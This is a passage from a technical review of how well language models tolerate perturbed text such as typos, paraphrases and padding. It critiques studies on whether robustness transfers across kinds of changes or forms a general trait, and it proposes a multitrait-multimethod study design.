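Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop in accuracy shrank in every category, and by about half in Chat Hard. But more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. In Safety, the drop shrank even though accuracy on transformed text fell by 2.2 points. In the other three categories, accuracy on transformed text rose by 3 to 4 points, which is better evidence of transfer because nearly all of the transformations there were new to the model.

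Some of this fits the overlap explanation, since a paraphrase can change vocabulary, word order, length and punctuation at once. But overlap doesn't easily explain the results in Chat Hard, where the drop from paraphrases hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4 points) while the drop from all other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. If the model had simply learnt to handle paraphrases and applied some of that skill to other changes, the drop from paraphrases should have shrunk most.

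The training method seems to matter as much as the examples. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with the same paraphrases added to its training data, each with the correct score, but without the penalty for inconsistency. In Chat, this model dropped 12.7 points on the other transformations, compared with 8.3 for the model with the penalty and 15.9 for the standard model. The penalty may discourage reliance on superficial features in general, including some that paraphrases seldom change.

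The consistent model's lower accuracy on original text does not necessarily make it worse in practice. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies and, separately, to choose replies for training a chat model. In both uses, a language model judge preferred the results from the consistent model, in up to 59% of cases. The judge had also written the paraphrases, so a human comparison would be more convincing.

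### Other recent training studies

Liu and colleagues provide a full set of cross-tests for one code-writing model with about a billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of 161 programming problems the model solved, with the relative drop from its own clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training text | Unaltered | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.3 | 14.3 (33%) | 18.4 (14%) | 18.9 (11%) |
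| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 (13%) | 15.2 (15%) | 16.6 (7%) |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 (15%) | 16.5 (4%) | 16.8 (2%) |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 (27%) | 17.6 (15%) | 20.0 (3%) |
| Mixture | 20.2 | 16.6 (18%) | 18.5 (8%) | 19.2 (5%) |

Training on word changes reduced the model's relative drop because its accuracy on unaltered text fell. The relative drop from character changes shrank by more than half, and the drop from sentence changes nearly disappeared. But compared with the model trained on unaltered text, it solved only 0.2 points more of the problems with character changes and 2.1 points fewer of those with sentence changes. It also solved fewer problems with word changes, the kind it was trained on.

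When the training and test families differed, relative drop improved in four of the six combinations, but accuracy improved in only two. The larger accuracy gain was 0.9 points, or between one and two problems. Only training on the mixture matched or beat training on unaltered text across all three families, and its one sizeable gain was 2.3 points on character changes. Most of these differences could be due to chance because the test is so small, but they provide no evidence that training on one family reliably helps with another.

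A model can also clean up its input instead of learning to tolerate the noise. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) altered characters and words in task instructions for Llama 3 and Flan-T5. Self-denoising, in which a language model removes the noise, gave substantially larger average gains than the alternatives they tried, including ensembles and supervised training. It worked even with a model that had no extra training, so that gain cannot come from practice on one kind of change. Self-denoising should also help with other changes that a model recognises as mistakes, such as missing letters, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a well-written paraphrase, which contains nothing to correct.

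Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, found that brief training on synthetic data helped models cope with several kinds of noise, none of which the data contained. Before ordinary training, they trained models on token sequences generated by 1,000 small random networks. The sequences are meaningless but follow hidden patterns. The researchers then trained the models on text they had corrupted in one of three ways: replacing whole passages with random tokens, shuffling tokens or damaging stretches of text. In all three cases, these models predicted clean text better than models without the synthetic training. They also did better after training on naturally noisy web pages.

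Pure random tokens gave almost no benefit, so the patterns mattered. Guo and colleagues found that the treated models had gradually learnt to give less weight to links between corrupted tokens. This is only indirect evidence about robustness suites, because the noise was in the training data and the test text was clean. But it suggests that a treatment can help with several kinds of noise if it teaches a more general skill than coping with one kind.

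### What a gain on one suite predicts about another

Suppose a developer trains a model on family A and a second suite gives weight w to each of its families B. The expected gain on that suite is

gain = Σ w × T(A→B) × (S(B, B) − S(0, B)).

If a suite were half swaps and half keyboard typos, the French model trained on full scrambles would gain 14.4 points from swaps (0.5 × 0.90 × 32.0) and lose 2.6 from keyboard typos (0.5 × (−0.17) × 30.6). The suite's average would rise by about 12 points even though the model had become worse at half of the test. A gain in a suite's overall score therefore doesn't show that the training helped with every family in it.

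Training against one kind of change can also make rankings by accuracy on altered text disagree, though they usually agree. The next table groups Belinkov and Bisk's French tests into two small suites, one of swaps and inner scrambles and the other of keyboard typos and natural errors. It uses average scores on each suite to rank the untreated model and the five models that were each trained on a single kind of noise.

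| Training text | Scrambling suite | Spelling suite |
|---|---|---|
| Inner scramble | 42.2 (1) | 12.2 (4) |
| Full scramble | 39.3 (2) | 9.9 (6) |
| Swaps | 38.1 (3) | 10.6 (5) |
| Natural errors | 10.4 (4) | 21.3 (2) |
| Unaltered | 10.1 (5) | 12.8 (3) |
| Keyboard typos | 9.6 (6) | 27.9 (1) |

Rho between the two rankings is −0.77, and the Czech results give the same value. Five of the six French models score within about 4 points of one another on clean text, while noise training changes some scores by 30 points, so clean accuracy does little to make the rankings agree. These conditions are extreme because the models are specialised for translation and a large share of the words contain errors. General-purpose models learn from much more varied text, so training on one suite's perturbations would probably change their scores less. But the agreement found among ordinary models may not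 hold for a model trained on one of the suites.

Developers who want to claim that training helps with more than the changes it covered can leave one family of changes out of training and test on it. The withheld family should affect the text in a different way, since the results for scrambling show that a milder version of a familiar change is too easy a test. Karpukhin and colleagues' separate test on Reddit posts, for example, showed that the gain on real spelling mistakes did not extend to informal writing in general.

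## Whether robustness is a single property of a model

Training a model on one kind of altered text often does little to help it handle another kind. Some models could still be more robust than others overall, just as some people are stronger than others overall even though cycling strengthens the legs and not the arms.

### Three hypotheses

Testing whether robustness is a single property of a model requires separating it from ability, as effective robustness does. A model's adjusted drop is the accuracy it loses to one family of changes on one task, minus the usual loss for models with the same clean accuracy. It equals effective robustness with the sign reversed.

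If robustness is a general trait, adjusted drops should agree across families and tasks. A model that loses unusually little to typos in film reviews should also lose unusually little to paraphrases of mathematics problems.

If robustness is a by-product of mastering a task, adjusted drops should be mostly sampling error. When a question is easy for a model, the model would answer it correctly however it was worded, and two models that are equally good at a task would have similar drops. The same model could be robust on an easy task and fragile on a hard one.

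If models have many separate sensitivities, adjusted drops should be repeatable but agree only between related families, such as typos and scanning errors. A model's adjusted drop on typos would then not help predict its adjusted drop on paraphrases.

All three could be partly true, in which case the useful question is how much of the variation each explains.

### The case that robustness comes with mastery

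Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the strongest published case for the by-product hypothesis. They ran nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They asked each question in 24 configurations, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two levels of randomness in word choice. One noise condition added no noise, one replaced the spaces with another character such as a tab, and one added a random 70-character string at both ends.

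Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the 54 model-dataset pairs. The kind of perturbation had only a minor effect on average performance, so they treat the kinds as interchangeable sources of noise. They also found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness in an existing benchmark of questions about tables. They conclude that robustness arises by itself as models master a task, and that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring it.

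Part of this conclusion is simple arithmetic. A model can only be inconsistent on a question if it gets at least one version wrong, so with 24 versions and accuracy p,

share of inconsistent questions ≤ 24(1 − p).

At 99% accuracy, a model can be inconsistent on at most 24% of questions. At 97%, the limit rises to 72%, and there is no limit once the error rate exceeds about 4%. Models were far more consistent on IMDB than this limit requires, so the limit alone does not explain the link between mastery and consistency there.

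### What the 92.4% includes

Pooling easy and hard datasets can produce a high correlation between accuracy and consistency, since nearly every model is accurate and consistent on IMDB and neither on GPQA. Similarly, height predicts reading ability very well among schoolchildren aged six to sixteen, because older children are both taller and better readers, but it is much less useful for guessing which of two ten-year-olds reads better.

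In the published accuracies, about 87% of the variance in performance across the 54 pairs lies between datasets, and 13% lies between models on the same dataset. Performance could therefore explain up to 87% of the variance in consistency even if the two were unrelated within each dataset. The reported figure is 92.4%, so they must also be related within datasets. But more than half of the within-dataset variance in performance comes from two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on two datasets, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The figure is therefore weak evidence about models of similar ability, which are the ones a robustness ranking would help to tell apart.

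The unexplained 7.6% also leaves sizeable differences in consistency. Given the fitted line's slope of 1.05, it implies that a typical pair lies about 6 points of consistency from the line. Some lie much further away. For example, the two gpt-oss models perform almost equally well on BoolQ but have consistencies of 78% and 56%. With 100 questions, this 22-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller model got about 94% of its answers right but changed its answer at least once on 44% of the questions.

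The larger model was also far more consistent on MMLU, where it led by 6 points in performance and the difference in consistency was 40%. A general robustness trait would make one model steadier on both tasks, but two models from the same developer are very weak evidence for such a trait. Every configuration also chose words at random when generating answers, so the smaller model may just give more variable answers, even to an unchanged question.

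### Small average effects

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the kinds of perturbation using analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a score among possible causes. The score was whether each answer was right or wrong, and no kind of perturbation accounted for more than about 0.5% of the variation.

Such shares are tiny because most of the variation comes from some questions being much harder than others, but the effects look bigger when converted back into accuracy. On MMLU, noise accounted for about 0.14% of the variation. With three equally common noise conditions, that share requires an accuracy gap of 3.4 to 3.9 percentage points between the best and worst conditions. On RewardBench, which tests how well models judge which of two replies is better, the gap must have been at least 6 points. Many suites rank models on differences smaller than that.

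Even if the average effects were zero, the kinds of change might not be equivalent. Suppose one model loses 10 points to typos and none to padding, and the reverse is true of another model. Each change lowers scores by 5 points on average, so the analysis would show no difference between the changes, even though the models rank in opposite orders under them. Separate sensitivities would appear in the interaction between model and perturbation, the part of a drop that neither the model's average nor the perturbation's average predicts. The published analysis gives only the average effect of each factor.

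The tests also covered few kinds of change. The only changes to the questions themselves were one paraphrase and two kinds of stray characters, because varying the number of worked examples or the randomness of the model's word choice does not alter a question. The tests included no typos, synonyms or dropped words. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test closed models and that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks.

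### The table benchmark

The correlation of 0.91 comes from *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of ten datasets with questions and other tasks about tables, which are presented in several formats and with perturbations. The benchmark includes closed models, which fills one of the gaps. But the correlation is calculated across datasets, using scores aggregated over models, so it shows that models are steadier on easier datasets but not whether some models are steadier than others.

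Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reprint the scores of 14 models on two of the datasets. ToRR's robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst results on the same question. The table gives the correlation across models between this score and performance.

| Dataset and models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions, all 14 models | 0.98 |
| WikiTableQuestions, the 11 models scoring at least 80% | 0.73 |
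| FinQA, all 14 models | −0.11 |
| FinQA, without Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 |

On WikiTableQuestions, the easier dataset, performance predicts robustness very well, but much of this relationship comes from three weak models. Among the other 11, performance explains only about half of the variance in robustness. On FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B has both the lowest performance (4%) and the highest robustness (0.63), because a model that fails every version of a question has no gap between its best and worst results.

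These figures allow a small test of whether robustness is a general trait. For each dataset, one can fit a line that predicts robustness from performance, then measure how far each model lies above or below it. A generally robust model should lie above the line on both datasets. For the 13 models other than Llama 3.1 8B, these differences correlate at −0.27 across the two datasets, which is not significantly different from zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, was more robust than expected on FinQA and less robust than expected on WikiTableQuestions. A strong general trait should have produced a clearly positive correlation, unless the scores are very noisy.

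### Brittlebench's opposite conclusion

Romanou and colleagues conclude from Brittlebench that robustness is "a distinct axis of model behavior" that average performance cannot reveal. They base this on splitting the variance of a model's answers into two parts. Let q be the share of a question's versions that a model answers correctly, and p its accuracy over all questions and versions. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of q between questions + average of q(1 − q).

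The variance between questions comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. The average of q(1 − q) comes from the model getting some versions of a question right and others wrong. Brittleness is this within-question part divided by the total variance, after each is summed over benchmarks.

Brittleness was roughly half for most of the open-weight models, large and small, and over a quarter for the two commercial models. Wording therefore accounts for a substantial part of the variation in a model's answers, even in larger models.

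But the score is less independent of performance than the conclusion suggests. Here are two invented models:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in every version | 60% | 90% |
| Questions wrong in every version | 20% | 0% |
| Questions right in half the versions | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Variance between questions | 0.160 | 0.0225 |
| Average variance within a question | 0.050 | 0.025 |
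| Brittleness | 24% | 53% |

Model H is inconsistent on half as many questions as model G, yet its brittleness score is more than twice as high because it has almost no questions that it always gets wrong. As models improve on a benchmark, their answers can become steadier while wording explains a growing share of the few errors that remain, so the two papers' main findings are compatible. Romanou and colleagues suggest that wording accounts for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA because many models have reached similar competence on them. Guessing may also contribute on GPQA, since a model that guesses anew at each version of a very hard question has a high brittleness score even if the wording has no effect on its answers.

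The score also includes ordinary randomness because each model answered each version only once. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the score as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

A second run would make it possible to subtract the randomness. If a model has a chance s of answering a particular version correctly, two runs disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), which is twice the variance between runs. If two runs of model H disagreed on 3% of answers, randomness would account for 0.015 of its within-question variance of 0.025, and its brittleness would fall from 53% to 21%.

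Brittleness combines all the perturbations, so it cannot distinguish a general trait from separate sensitivities either. The drops for each family can, at least roughly. The correlation between drops for families a and b, with clean accuracy c held fixed, is

r(ab, c fixed) = (r(ab) − r(ac)r(bc)) / √((1 − r(ac)²)(1 − r(bc)²)).

Holding clean accuracy fixed lowers the mean rho between Brittlebench's families from 0.02 to −0.13. This would be expected if there were no general robustness trait, but a moderate one could also go undetected with eight models and noisy drops. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the adjusted drops reflect separate sensitivities or mostly sampling error.

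### Raising one model's accuracy

Comparisons between models can't rule out the effects of other differences between them. Romanou and colleagues also ran an experiment on a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, which comes closer to testing whether mastery brings robustness. They had it answer the same questions with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before answering. They then repeated the test with typos, dropped function words and extra spaces, leaving out questions where their program could not find an answer in the reply.

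| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 92.00% | 93.02% |
| Accuracy on altered questions | 89.21% | 90.64% |
| Drop | 2.79 points | 2.38 points |

They conclude that reasoning only weakly reduces brittleness, and the 0.41-point improvement is indeed small. But reasoning didn't raise accuracy by much either. It removed about 13% of the errors on the original questions and about 15% of the drop. The errors and the drop shrank together, as they should if robustness is a by-product of mastery.

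The result would be more persuasive if the accuracy gain were larger. Reasoning may also help directly with altered text, for instance by letting the model correct a misspelt question before solving it. A better test would raise a model's ability on a task by teaching it the subject using only clean text, then check whether its losses to every family of changes fell in proportion.

### Different effects inside a model

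Chan and colleagues looked for separate sensitivities inside GPT-2. They altered 30% of a text in various ways and measured the effect on the model's output and on its activations at each layer.

Replacing random tokens and replacing random words changed the model's continuation of the text by nearly the same amount, 0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the text with random tokens was much harder for the model to predict, with a negative log-likelihood of 8.6 compared with 7.4. The values computed inside the model also changed by different amounts, most for typos and random characters and comparatively little for shuffling.

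Attention heads, the parts of the model that select which earlier tokens to use, also responded differently to shuffling and to random characters. Under shuffling, the more a head normally attended to the previous token, the more its attention tended to narrow relative to other heads' (a correlation of −0.67). With random characters, the correlation was only −0.22. This makes sense because shuffling destroys the order of the tokens but leaves the tokens intact.

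These results make it plausible that models have separate sensitivities to different kinds of text changes, since those changes disturb different parts of the computation. But some models could still be more robust in general, just as one person may withstand cold, hunger and lack of sleep better than another, even though each affects the body differently. Testing this requires comparing many models, and this part of the study covered only GPT-2. Some of the internal differences may also arise because typos and random characters change how the text divides into tokens, so the positions being compared no longer match.

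### Robust to what, and by how much

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model robust, without further detail, leaves the claim incomplete. They define robustness as a relation with four parts:

- the target, which is the thing that should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy on a task
- the modifier, which is the thing that changes, such as the wording of the questions
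- the domain, which is the range of changes under consideration
- the tolerance, which is how far the target may move.

In their notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M within a domain D and a tolerance α if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d is the distance between the original target and the target after someone has set the modifier to m. The word "do" marks an intervention. A perturbation suite intervenes because it changes the text itself instead of comparing texts that happen to differ.

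The definition explains several disagreements between suites. Two suites may have different targets, such as accuracy and consistency, or different domains, such as one typo per question and ten. Since the condition must hold for every change in the domain, widening the domain can only make robustness harder to achieve. The right tolerance depends on the use. For example, Freiesleben and Grote say that a model supporting clinical decisions needs a stricter tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

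They argue that one definition covers all the phenomena called robustness, so the term is not a vague label for unrelated things. They also argue that robustness does not reduce to generalization, meaning good performance on new data that resembles the training data, because robustness concerns what happens when conditions change.

However, robustness can have a single definition without being a single trait. "Allergic" has one definition, but a person who is allergic to nuts may have no trouble with pollen. On the relational view, robustness is a general trait only if models that are robust for one choice of target, domain and tolerance tend to be robust for the others, which has to be tested empirically. The definition is compatible with all three hypotheses.

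### A study that could decide

Psychologists faced the same kind of question about traits such as honesty and sociability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating every measurement with every other.

One of their examples shows why a single method is not enough. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but a word-association test of the same traits correlated with the ratings at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings agreed mainly because they came from the same method. Children who liked a classmate probably rated that classmate highly on everything. Without the second method, the agreement could have been mistaken for evidence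 of a general good character.

A robustness suite could produce the same illusion. In Brittlebench, for example, a model that often omits the answer tag will look fragile under several families of changes. A study should therefore measure each family with at least two suites that have different code, questions and scoring rules. The families correspond to traits and the suites to methods. The table shows the correlations between adjusted drops that each hypothesis predicts. The last column covers the case where the agreement comes from the suite itself.

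| Drops compared | General trait | By-product of mastery | Separate sensitivities | Effect of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family and suite, different questions | High | Near 0 | High | High |
| Same family, different suites | High | Near 0 | High | Near 0 |
| Different families, same suite | High | Near 0 | Low unless related | High |
| Different families and suites | High | Near 0 | Low unless related | Near 0 |

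Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for accepting that tests measure distinct traits. First, two methods of measuring the same trait should agree to a useful degree. Second, they should agree better than measurements of different traits by different methods do. Third, they should also agree better than measurements of different traits by the same method do. Fourth, the pattern of correlations between traits should be similar whichever methods are used. If measurements of resistance to typos and to paraphrases met all four conditions, each kind of resistance would be a separate property.

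They also warn that testing a narrow range of subjects, such as only leading models whose scores drop by similar amounts, lowers correlations, as unreliable tests do. If two methods disagree about a trait, both may be poor measures, one may be measuring something else, or the trait may not be a single property. A study can also show only that a trait differs from the others it included. For example, robustness to typos might prove separate from robustness to paraphrases but not from robustness to dropped words.

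Factor analysis can summarise such a table when it becomes large. It looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why scores correlate. Each test has a loading λ on each factor, which shows how strongly that factor affects it. With uncorrelated factors, the predicted correlation between tests a and b is

r(ab) = Σ λ(a)λ(b),

where the sum runs over the factors. If a single factor had loadings of 0.8 on typos, 0.7 on padding and 0.6 on paraphrases, the three correlations would be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A general trait should produce one factor with sizeable loadings on every family. Separate sensitivities should produce several factors, each limited to a few related families, and an effect of the suite should produce one factor per suite. If robustness is a by-product of mastery, there should be hardly any shared variance left to explain.

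In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to the ordinary accuracy of 60 models on 44 tasks. They found eight factors, and the tasks did not always group by format. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but they loaded most heavily on different factors, while scoring summaries for faithfulness and solving arithmetic problems shared one. Families of perturbations could be just as misleading, and "word-level changes", for example, might cover two or three unrelated sensitivities.

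Maimon and colleagues averaged each task over three prompts, which smooths out the effect of wording, so their analysis cannot answer the question about robustness. Their sample of 60 models is still a good guide to the size of study required. At that size, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.67, far narrower than eight models would give. The 60 models may amount to fewer independent cases, however, because they came from 24 model families, and related models probably share weaknesses.

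A reasonable design would use 60 models, four families of changes, two suites, and an easy and a hard task, with 2,000 questions for each combination. That comes to 1.92 million answers to altered questions, about 15 times as many as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected. The researchers would also need answers to the unaltered questions and at least two runs of each version, to separate the effect of wording from randomness. The two suites should use different questions to measure clean accuracy, so that their drops share no error.

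### What a user can conclude from one suite

Without such a study, a result from one suite is best read as applying to the changes, severity and tasks in that suite. "Claude Opus 4.5 is robust to messy text" goes well beyond the evidence. A better claim, based on the Brittlebench results, would be:

*On six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 1.9 points of average accuracy when five stray spaces, newlines or quotation marks were added to each end of the prompt (95% interval across benchmarks: 0.2 to 4.8 points).*

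This specifies the target, the modifier, the domain and the size of the effect. A user who can tolerate a 5-point drop could accept the model for prompts with this kind of padding, if their task resembles the benchmarks, but a user who can tolerate only 2 points could not be confident, because the interval extends well past 2. Neither could assume that the model handles misspellings equally well, since it lost 4.3 points to typos in the same suite.
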